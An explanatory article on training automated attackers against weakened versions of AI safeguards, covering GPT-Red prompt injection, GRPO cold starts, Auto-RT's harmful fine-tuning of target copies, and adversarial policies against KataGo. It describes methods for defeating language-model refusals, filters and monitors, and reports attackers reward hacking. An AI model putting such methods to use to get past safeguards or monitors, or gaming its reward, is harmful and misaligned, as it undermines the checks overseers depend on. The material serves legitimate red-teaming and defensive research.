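# Training automated attackers against weakened versions of a safeguard

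## Why an attacker might need an easier target, and what can go wrong

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of large language models red-team their safeguards. A safeguard can be the model's own trained resistance to harmful requests, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or a monitor, usually another model, that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm. People used to do most of this red-teaming by hand, but developers now give a growing part of it to automated attackers, which are language models trained by trial and error to write attacks.

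When an attacker learns by trial and error and none of its attempts gets past the safeguard, there is no signal that one attempt was better than another, and training stalls. So the stronger a safeguard is, the harder it is to train an attacker that can test it. One remedy is to train the attacker on a weakened version of the safeguard, and either switch to the real one later or train on both together. This works only if the attacks transfer, meaning that what the attacker learned on the weakened version still works at full strength. Researchers have tried this idea, or something close to it, in the board game Go, the red-teaming of language models, image classification and reward modelling, with mixed results.

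### What developers want from an attacker

The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent that reads them obeys the attacker instead of the user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) used it to measure the robustness of new models, and included its attacks in GPT-5.6's training so that the model would learn to resist them.

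Human testers can do the measuring, but they struggle to supply the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, human exercises take a long time to design and run, and cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. They may also miss many working attacks. On a replica of a prompt-injection contest, the GPT-Red model found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that the model does not find.

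A single working attack can reveal a flaw in a test, but training data needs a wide range of attacks, because a model trained against a narrow set soon learns to resist those and stays vulnerable to others. Test results are also ambiguous when the attacker fails. The safeguard may be strong or the attacker may be weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### How reinforcement learning rewards an attack

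In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple form of this to prompt injection. The attacker receives a description of the user's task and of the hostile task it should get the target agent to carry out. It then writes text, which the experimenters insert into something the agent will read. The reward is 1 if the agent carries out the hostile task and 0 otherwise.

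A reward of 1 or 0 is hard to interpret without other rewards to compare it with. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore samples several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attack out of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. A success thus has more weight when successes are rare, which suits a hard target well, provided that at least one attempt in the group succeeds.

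The attacker learns only from this reward, so flaws in the reward lead to flaws in the attacker. Wallace and colleagues give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering parts of the environment that a real adversary could not touch. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that early runs with one goal and a reward taken directly from one automatic detector produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, meaning attacks that scored well without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Weakening the target also changes the reward, because the attacker now earns it for defeating something other than the safeguard the developer cares about. Most of the problems described below result from this change.

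### The cold start

When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same is true when every attempt succeeds. Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of an informative group is

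1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

The first term subtracted is the chance that all *K* attempts fail, and the other is the chance that all of them succeed. For groups of eight, and for much larger groups of 64, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Informative groups, *K* = 8 | Informative groups, *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
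| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, an attacker that makes attempts in groups of eight needs about 125 groups, or a thousand attempts, to get one informative group. Each attempt may require running an AI agent through a whole task. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't increase the number of successes per attempt, and no group size helps when the success rate *s* is 0. This state, in which every early attack fails and reinforcement learning has no signal, is called the cold start.

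The success rate *s* varies from task to task, and Yin and colleagues average the formula over all the tasks in the training set. The average success rate can therefore be a misleading guide to how many groups are informative. If the attacker succeeds 1% of the time on every task, 7.7% of its groups of eight are informative. If it always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but no group is informative.

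The problem is general. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same zero gradient for any prompt on which all sampled answers earn equal reward. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same calculation to identify a suitable range of success rates for training on problems with checkable answers. Between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups provide a training signal, which is what the formula gives for groups of eight.

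A better algorithm may not solve this. PISmith, the algorithm that Yin and colleagues use, extends GRPO in two ways meant for scarce rewards. It adds a bonus for varied output when the average reward is low, and it enlarges the advantage of rare successes. When no attack succeeds, the advantage is zero, so enlarging it has no effect. The bonus still keeps the attacker's output changing, but with no success to reinforce, the changes have no particular direction and may or may not lead to an attack that works.

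*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes the same obstacle in a puzzle unrelated to security. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given tip. It never sampled a correct answer. Its score stayed at zero under a variant of GRPO and under three methods designed for scarce rewards, two of which give credit for individual steps and one of which encourages at least one correct answer among many. The step-by-step methods failed because they count a step as good if it makes eventual success more likely, which can't be measured when the model never succeeds. When a more capable model estimated the value of each step, some steps did receive credit, but training still failed. The GRPO variant did learn to solve the large networks once the training data was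 changed to an equal mix of large networks and smaller ones, with five branches of five nodes each.

An attacker stuck in a cold start is also misleading as a test, because its success rate is zero, the same as a good attacker's would be against a perfect safeguard. Yin and colleagues obtained 0% when they trained an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and 45.0% within ten attempts per test case when they trained the same attacker on progressively harder targets first. A measured zero also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. One of their partly trained attackers failed 1,800 times in a row against the same model. If those attempts were independent, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as one in 600. At that rate only about 1.3% of groups of eight attempts would be informative, so the difference between zero and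 one in 600 hardly matters for training, though it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite danger, a target so weak that nearly every attack succeeds. Because *s* depends on the attacker as much as on the target, a target that suits the attacker at the start of training may be far too easy by the middle. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) examined this with school mathematics problems, re-measuring each problem's difficulty for the model as it learned. Training that stayed with problems of medium difficulty reached 64.5% accuracy. Moving on to somewhat harder problems raised this to 65.9%, but a further increase in difficulty lowered it to 64.1%. These differences are small, they come from only three runs, and the experiment did not involve safeguards, so the result gives only modest support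 for raising the difficulty as the learner improves while keeping some successes in reach.

### Ways to weaken a target

If the target is a model trained to resist attacks, a developer can weaken a copy by partly undoing that training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, fine-tuned copies of a target on harmful questions with harmful answers. Using more of this data makes a copy weaker, so a developer can make a series of progressively weaker copies from one model. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, used three such copies and trained their attacker on the weakest first. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. When Liu and colleagues assumed they had no access, they instead put examples into the target's prompt, which lowers its resistance while the examples remain there. A developer can also get weak copies with less work from the training run itself.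 Developers usually save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and an early checkpoint is an unfinished version of the safeguard.

A developer can also leave the target's weights unchanged and give it less computation, such as a shallower search in a game or less reasoning before a language model answers. How much this weakens the target varies. When Yin and colleagues ran an already trained attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra at low, middle and high reasoning effort, it succeeded within ten attempts in 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of test cases, respectively. A difference that small would probably not be enough to help an attacker that starts from nothing. Substituting a smaller or older model can make the target far easier, but that model may have little in common with the real safeguard and may have weaknesses the safeguard doesn't share.

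The developer has two simpler options with filters and monitors. Many of these safeguards give each input or action a suspicion score and block anything above a threshold, which the developer can raise for training. If the real threshold is 0.5 and the training threshold is 0.8, an attack that scores 0.7 gets through and earns a reward, though the real monitor would have caught it. If a system has several layers of defence, the developer can instead remove one. Wallace and colleagues ran one of their tests of GPT-5.6 on the model alone, without the protections that surround it in a product, and they note that this inflates the attack success rate above what real attackers would achieve. They did this for evaluation, but a developer could do the same to make training easier.

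### Nested failures and artefacts

Practice on a weakened version makes most sense if every attack that defeats the real safeguard also defeats the weakened one (nested failures). Liu and colleagues base their method on this assumption. They treat the inputs that make the original model behave dangerously as a region inside the weakened copy's larger region. If they are right, an attacker that searches only among the copy's failures misses no attack that works on the original. It also saves work, because the attacker can skip testing the original with attacks that the copy resists.

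For some kinds of weakening the condition holds by construction. An attack that scores below 0.5 also scores below 0.8, so raising a monitor's threshold can only add to its failures. The same goes for removing a layer, as long as each layer decides independently and any one of them can block. (If one layer rewrites the text before the next reads it, the guarantee lapses.)

With retrained copies and substitute models, there is no guarantee that the original will give a safe answer whenever the weakened version does. Liu and colleagues report that this held in most cases for their weakened copy, which is encouraging, but the condition requires it to hold in every case. A substitute may break the condition quite badly. For example, a small model may lose track of a hostile instruction with many steps and do nothing harmful, while a more capable model follows it to the end. The substitute is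 then harder to defeat with this attack than the original, and an attacker that trains on it learns to abandon an attack that would have worked.

Even with perfect nesting, the weakened version can have flaws that the real safeguard lacks. It may fail in a thousand ways, only ten of which the real safeguard shares. The other 990 are artefacts, flaws that exist only because someone modified the training target. The attack that scored 0.7 in the monitor example exploits an artefact. Heavier modification can introduce stranger ones. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a copy on too much harmful data disrupted its ability to generate text, so its answers became inconsistent. Weakening the copy beyond that point did not produce better attacks on the original.

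The network puzzle shows how easily a learner falls into this. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried mixing in two kinds of much easier network. One kind had only two branches, and the model learned to check two branches and then answer, even when there were ten. The other had branches of only two nodes, so a single lookup in the list of connections gave the answer, and the model never learned to search and turn back. In both runs it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. The easy networks provided the reward needed to remedy a cold start, but they rewarded habits that were useless on the real task.

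In the same experiment, a model trained on equal parts of all four network sizes learned the hardest size, so the very easy examples did no lasting harm as long as suitable ones were included. By analogy, a developer who cannot tell in advance which weakened version of a safeguard is right might train the attacker against several. This extrapolates from one small model and one puzzle, where the experimenters knew that the mix included a suitable difficulty.

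### Two strategies: a worked example

Training can favour the wrong strategy even when failures are nested, meaning that every attack that defeats the real safeguard would also defeat the weakened version. Suppose an attacker has two strategies. Strategy A defeats the weakened version 60% of the time but never defeats the real safeguard. Strategy B defeats the weakened version 20% of the time and the real safeguard 5% of the time. The developer wants the attacker to learn B, but training against the weakened version favours A because it receives three times as much reward.

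*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and maximises its average reward. It shows that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate found by multiplying each outcome's probability by its advantage over the average reward, then subtracting one product from the other. For the two strategies, with *p* as the share of attempts that use A, this rate is 0.8 × *p* × (1 − *p*). The rate is positive for every mixture, so A always gains on B, but it shrinks as A takes over. B's share therefore falls gradually, and how much is left at the switch depends on how long the developer has trained on the weakened version.

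Only B succeeds against the real safeguard, so the share of attempts that still use B determines how many groups of eight are informative. If half use it, the success rate is 2.5% and about 18% of groups are informative. If a tenth use it, the rate is 0.5% and about 4% of groups are informative, which is low but workable. If one in a hundred uses it, only 0.4% of groups are informative. If B has disappeared, the attacker is back in the cold start, after a period of training in which its score looked excellent. While some B remains, training on the real safeguard will make it more common again, because A no longer gets any reward. The switch to the real safeguard must therefore happen before B is too rare to sample.

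In practice, attackers do settle on one or a few kinds of attack, which researchers call mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues often saw it when they trained against a single defending model. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the best attacker succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on goals outside its training, against 20.87% for the untrained model it started from, but the trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less diverse on average. Sinha and colleagues propose countering mode collapse by dividing each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs. In their idealised setting, the learner then spreads its attempts in proportion to reward, which here would leave B with a quarter of them and make nearly 10% of groups informative after the switch. They tested the correction on grid worlds, reasoning tasks and molecule design, but not on attackers. Applying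 it to attackers would require a way to tell when two attacks use the same strategy.

Instead of switching, a developer can run each attack against both targets and add the rewards, as Liu and colleagues do. An attack then earns 0 if it fails on both, 1 if it defeats only the weakened copy and 2 if it defeats both. The real safeguard therefore affects the reward from the start of training, but the sum still favours strategy A, which never defeats the real safeguard, over strategy B. A earns 0.60 on average and B earns 0.25. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the summed reward does not have the form for which reward-shaping theory guarantees that the best strategy stays the same.

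One fix is to multiply the reward from the weakened version by a weight *w* below 1. A then earns 0.60*w* on average and B earns 0.20*w* + 0.05, so B earns more only if *w* is below 0.125. At a weight of 0.1, B earns only slightly more than A, 0.07 compared with 0.06. To choose such a weight, the developer would have to know how often each strategy defeats the real safeguard, but during a cold start those rates all appear to be zero.

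Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, the size of the reward cancels out whenever no attempt in the group defeats the real safeguard. Rewards of 0 and 0.1 then give practically the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. With attempts split evenly between A and B, about 82% of groups of eight contain no success against the real safeguard, and in all of them A is reinforced as strongly as if the weight were 1. A small weight makes a difference only in groups that do contain such a success, and the attacker had too few of those to begin with. Variants that skip the division, such as the one Prakash and Buvanesh used, do not have this problem.

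## Go: adversaries trained against earlier and shallower versions of KataGo

The best-documented case of an attacker that practised on weakened versions of its target is in the board game Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of moving, two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo can stand in for a safeguard here. The attacker ultimately has to defeat it at full strength, and each win counts as a successful attack.

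The attackers play Go so badly that a novice on the research team beat both of the main ones. The attackers beat KataGo only by leading it into particular blunders, so their wins reveal flaws in KataGo rather than greater overall skill.

### Two ways to weaken KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search algorithm. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play straight from these probabilities, but it normally looks ahead first, following promising lines of play and using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Each step of this look-ahead is called a visit, and the number of visits per move determines how much KataGo searches. One visit per move means no search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of the time played like a weak professional without search, and better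 than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move.

Researchers can weaken KataGo by reducing its search or by using an older network. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from its whole training history, and Wang and colleagues refer to these checkpoints by number. Checkpoint 39 is a small, early network, and checkpoint 505 was the strongest when they ran their main experiments.

### Training against a fixed opponent

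KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attackers by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers learned only from their own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker also searches, usually with 600 visits per move. An ordinary search would assume that KataGo plays as the attacker would, so it would predict KataGo's replies badly. The attacker's search therefore queries KataGo's network at every point where KataGo is to move. A faster version picks the move directly from the network's probabilities, as if KataGo did not search. An exact version reruns KataGo's own search at each such point, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Both versions require the attacker to be able to run a copy of KataGo, but not to have access to its weights.

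The attacker's network starts from random weights and would lose almost every game against a strong opponent, which is the same cold-start problem. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. The attacker first played a weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, which was 50% at first and 75% once the opponent began to use search.

A losing attacker can learn more in Go than in language-model red-teaming. The Go attackers inherited KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict things like the opponent's next move and who will own each point at the end, so the network learns something even from lost games. An attacker trained only on a reward of 1 or 0 lacks these extra prediction targets, so a curriculum that works in Go might still leave it unable to improve.

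### An attack that needed a target without search

The first attacker, the pass-adversary, trained against six KataGo checkpoints in turn, from 127 to 505, all playing without search. It then won 99.9% of its games against checkpoint 505 without search. Training took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The pass-adversary takes one corner and leaves scattered stones in areas that KataGo dominates. A human opponent would agree that those stones are lost, but the scoring rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use give no credit for an area with enemy stones still in it. KataGo passes anyway, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with KataGo behind. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

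A small amount of search by KataGo was enough to stop the pass-adversary. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% if it used a simulation that took less compute. At 16 visits, even the exact simulation won just 8%, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. Giving the adversary more search did not help when KataGo used 8 visits. The flaw is therefore an artefact of running KataGo with less search than normal.

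Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The rule barely changed KataGo's general strength, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the version with the rule.

The pass-adversary may not have needed a curriculum. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. Another script, which placed stones at random along the outer edge, won 45% of games against checkpoint 505 without search when KataGo played black. An untrained attacker may therefore have been able to win some games from the start. With the passing rule in place, such scripts won almost no games, so starting from scratch was probably much harder for the next attacker.

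### Twenty-eight stages to a stronger attack

The next attacker, the cyclic-adversary, trained only against versions of KataGo that followed the passing rule. Its curriculum began at a much earlier checkpoint, number 39, whose network was as small as the attacker's own. The first eleven stages used successive checkpoints up to number 505, all without search. The other seventeen kept checkpoint 505 and doubled its search budget at each stage, from 2 visits to 131,072.

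The resulting attack exploits a different flaw. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to the ring several times as information travels round it, and so rates the ring as much safer than it is.

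This attack did carry over to deep search. Against checkpoint 505 with the passing rule, the cyclic-adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Without the passing rule, the adversary won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits is about 76 times the largest search budget it faced in training. Each of those last two win rates comes from only 50 games, so the 72% could plausibly be anything from 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel at ten million visits, which tends to make it somewhat weaker than the same number of visits on one thread. Even so, ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and few users would run KataGo that way.

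Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. The late stages used a lot of compute because KataGo searched deeply in every game. After 750 GPU-days, the attacker won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days added less than two percentage points. They may have helped more at higher visit counts, because the finished attacker sets longer traps, which take more search to detect.

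### What carried over from one version to another

The cyclic-adversary changed strategy several times over its 28 training stages, according to a Go expert on the team who looked at games from different points in training. Early on, it beat checkpoint 39 by exploiting that network's poor judgement of when groups were in danger, with no consistent plan that the expert could make out. These attacks did not transfer well to checkpoints 127 and 505. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker had a recognisable method that beat both networks without search, but it won almost no games at 4,096 visits. The ring attack became dominant at around 270 million steps, but took until nearly 500 million to work well against an opponent that searched.

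So a curriculum can succeed even if the first attacks it teaches are useless at full strength. The attacker seems to have kept enough skill from the early stages to win some games at the next one, where it could find a better strategy. This is more hopeful than the example of strategies A and B, in which the attacker had to retain the useful strategy while training on the weakened version. But the stages have to be close enough together for the attacker to find its next strategy before the old one stops working altogether.

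Transfer also failed in the other direction. As the attacker improved against checkpoint 505, its win rate against checkpoint 39 fell, so some attacks that beat the stronger network failed against the weaker one. The expert's explanation was that checkpoint 39, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the group under attack.

Limiting the search budget came closer to nesting. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search further. At 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. After extra search had corrected a mistake, searching even further almost never brought the mistake back. Ten hand-picked positions can't establish a rule, but the result is what one would expect when the network stays the same and only the amount of search changes. A target with limited search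 can still have many weaknesses that the full-search version lacks, as the pass-adversary showed.

The passing rule also created an artefact. In some positions, which Go players call seki, whoever moves first in a contested area loses stones there, so the right decision is to pass. The rule prevented KataGo from doing so. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker, starting from the weights of checkpoint 63, that repeatedly set up such positions. It beat the protected KataGo but lost to the unmodified program. The rule was meant to make KataGo stronger, so any modification to a training target can create artefacts, not just one that weakens it. To check that the cyclic-adversary was not also exploiting the rule, the researchers ran it against unmodified KataGo at 4,096 visits, where it won 97.3% of games.

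The researchers also tried the cyclic-adversary, without further training, on two other programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but the attacker's search was still simulating KataGo and so kept predicting the wrong replies. The Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing by hand, the expert used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else had set up. The idea behind the attack transferred much better than the trained network did. A developer who measures only whether a trained attacker beats a new target could therefore underestimate the danger.

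### KataGo's defences and the renewed attacks

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the cyclic-adversary won only 5.9% of games against the new network playing without search, and none of 400 games against the network searching with 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training with a new curriculum, first against an intermediate checkpoint from KataGo's defensive training at 32 to 1,600 visits, then against the May 2023 network at 32 to 2,048. After 1,155 more GPU-days, the attacker won 47% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings. Over the same training, its win rate against the old checkpoint 505 fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. By a rough extrapolation, reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would have taken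 about 10,000 GPU-days, so the defence had greatly increased the compute needed for an attack but had not removed the flaw.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by attacking three kinds of defence. The first was KataGo's continuing training on ring positions, which they tested on its networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the updated KataGo. The third was a Go program they trained from scratch using a vision transformer, to see whether KataGo's convolutional design caused its vulnerability.

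All three defenses remained vulnerable. A new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The final attacker of the nine rounds won 42% against the final defender at the same number of visits, although that defender was good at beating all the earlier attackers. After further training, the cyclic-adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic-adversary had won 2.5% against the transformer at 512 visits.

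In the nine rounds, an attacker that could beat one defender could generally beat all the earlier ones too. But each of those defenders was a lightly retrained copy of the last, whereas KataGo's best networks took tens of thousands of times as much computation to train as its first, so the same pattern may not hold between them. The transformer's vulnerability to the ring attack appeared early in training and tended to grow as the program became stronger, so a very early checkpoint can be a poor substitute for the full-strength program.

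### How large a step an attacker can take

Wang and colleagues don't report training the same attacker against full-strength KataGo from the start, without a curriculum. Their results show that a curriculum can produce an attack that works at full strength, but not how much of the success is due to the curriculum. The closest they come to a comparison is a remark that, for their renewed attack, continuing from the run against the intermediate checkpoint gave a better win rate than starting a fresh curriculum with the May 2023 network at one visit. However, the attacker that continued had also had more training, which could explain the difference.

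Tseng and colleagues provide better evidence, mostly from failures. One of their attackers stalled when its opponent's search budget jumped from 4 visits to 8, but made progress again when they raised the budget one visit at a time over that range. In the fourth of the nine rounds, the attacker trained against an unfinished version of the new defender at 128 visits. It then moved to the finished defender at 64 visits, where it won 3% of games and did not improve. More practice against the unfinished version raised this only to 5%. Starting against the finished defender at 4 visits and building up from there worked. The researchers concluded that they could probably have skipped the unfinished version and saved 420 GPU-days. In later rounds they used only the search budget to set the difficulty.

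That is the clearest practical finding in the Go work about how to weaken a target, though it comes from a single round with no controlled comparison. The finished network at low search has exactly the weights that the attacker must eventually beat, while an unfinished checkpoint has different weights and perhaps different flaws.

A curriculum can also be too slow. One attacker, the continuous-adversary, trained for 1,098 GPU-days against a long series of successive KataGo networks released up to December 2023. Another, the big-adversary, trained for only 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, starting at 16 visits and doubling up to 1,024. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the big-adversary won 35% of games and the continuous-adversary 27%, even though only the continuous-adversary had trained against the series of networks up to that one. Tseng and colleagues suspect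 that the long curriculum caused the weaker result, but they also think the continuous-adversary may by chance have settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

When the training target used fewer than 100 visits, Tseng and colleagues switched on the passing rule so that the attacker would not rediscover the useless passing trick. This is an easy way to deal with an artefact that the developer already knows about. They also found that they had accidentally weakened the target, because KataGo's usual training settings make it choose moves less carefully than its playing settings do. Some attackers won far more often in training than in tests. In the ninth round, a rising win rate in training did not lead to better test results until the researchers made the settings match.

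One attacker learned to exploit a weakness in the reward by dragging games out until they hit the move limit, when the training system scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than an ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

### Which attacks survived deeper search

Deep search takes a lot of compute, so Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers against KataGo at small search budgets and hoped the attacks would still work at larger ones. Some did, but others failed just beyond the range they had trained on. None of the six attackers below trained against KataGo using more than 1,024 visits.

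| Attacker | Starting point | Target | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-adversary | Early version of the cyclic-adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% at 512 visits, falling sharply beyond |
| Atari-adversary | Early version of the cyclic-adversary | Final defender of the nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Stall-adversary | Finished cyclic-adversary | Final defender of the nine rounds | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |
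| Continuous-adversary | Attacker from May 2023 | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Big-adversary | Attacker from May 2023 | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Final attacker of the nine rounds | Attacker from the eighth round | Final defender of the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |

The stall-adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits but rarely won at 4,096, so a high win rate against the weakened version is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer to a stronger one. The choice of target doesn't explain why some attacks transferred and others didn't, because three of the attackers faced the same defender and only one still won at high visit counts.

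An attacker's starting point may affect how well it does. The early version of the cyclic-adversary had trained for only 164 GPU-days and could beat KataGo only without search. Both attackers that started from it failed at high budgets, and the atari-adversary's method still resembled the early version's. Attackers that started from something already effective against deep search mostly did better, but the stall-adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary and still failed. Tseng and colleagues suggest total training, the order of the curriculum and chance as other possible explanations. The six attackers differ in several ways at once, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

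When the researchers initialised an attacker with KataGo's own weights, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had made visible progress. They stopped the run there, so it might have improved with more training. The early version of the cyclic-adversary was a much better starting point despite being far worse at Go, presumably because it had already learned to exploit its opponent.

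Progress was also hard to forecast. The original cyclic-adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search budgets. The atari-adversary improved steadily and then levelled off. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether more training would have produced a similar breakthrough, so they did not treat its failure at high search budgets as proof that the defender was secure at those budgets.

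### The same curriculum against AlphaZero, and later work

Timbers and colleagues (2022) independently developed much the same method in *Approximate Exploitability*. They measured the worst-case performance of agents in several games by training an opponent to beat each one. For Go, they attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. As in the KataGo work, the attacker's search predicted replies with the opponent's own network, and the curriculum raised the opponent's search budget, but it did not vary the checkpoint. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Estimates of AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from one of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. The attack therefore worked against a strong, searching opponent after a curriculum that weakened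 only the search, though the opponent's search budget was far smaller than the one the cyclic-adversary overcame.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the cyclic-adversary against a network that combines convolutional layers, which relate neighbouring points, with transformer layers, which can relate distant ones. Tseng and colleagues say this design is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to attacks that use rings of stones.

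*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticises the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero for relying on computationally intensive reinforcement learning and tree search. It proposes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. This avoids the cold start, so no weakened target is needed. But finding a losing position is easier than reaching it against an opponent that chooses its own moves, as Wang and colleagues point out about a board they constructed by hand. When KataGo played both sides from that position, the colour that should always win lost 40% of the time, but in a full game KataGo could avoid the position.

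## Copies of the target with their safety training partly undone

The researchers who attacked KataGo could choose from an existing series of weaker opponents. Developers of language models usually release only the finished model, so anyone else who wants a weaker target has to make one. In Auto-RT, the most direct test of this approach, Liu and colleagues made a weaker copy of the target by harmful fine-tuning and trained an attacker against the copy and the original at the same time. They tested the method on 16 open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion.

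### How Auto-RT trains its attacker

The attacker consists of two small language models. The first writes a strategy, a short general instruction for rewording a request. The second applies that strategy to a particular harmful request and sends the result to the target. A separate classifier judges whether the target's answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues trained only the model that writes strategies. Each strategy has to work on many different requests, so it succeeds less often than an attack tailored to one request would.

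The requests come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Half of them were used for training and half for testing. An attacker's score is the average success rate of its 100 best strategies on the test half. Choosing strategies by their test results inflates every method's score, so comparisons between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

Auto-RT adds early termination to ordinary reinforcement learning, along with an extra point for attacks that defeat the degraded copy. Before sending an attack to either model, Auto-RT checks that the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and that the reworded request still means the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. Liu and colleagues added early termination because an attacker that almost never succeeds starts to optimise for these side conditions instead of for successful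 attacks, as they are the only part of its reward it can still improve.

### What the reward assumes about the copy

Adding the two rewards makes sense if every attack that defeats the original also defeats the copy. In practice, the copy may resist an attack that defeats the original, and a plain sum would give that attack 1 point. Liu and colleagues rewrite the reward so that such an attack gets 0, on the grounds that when the copy's answer was safe, the original's usually was too.

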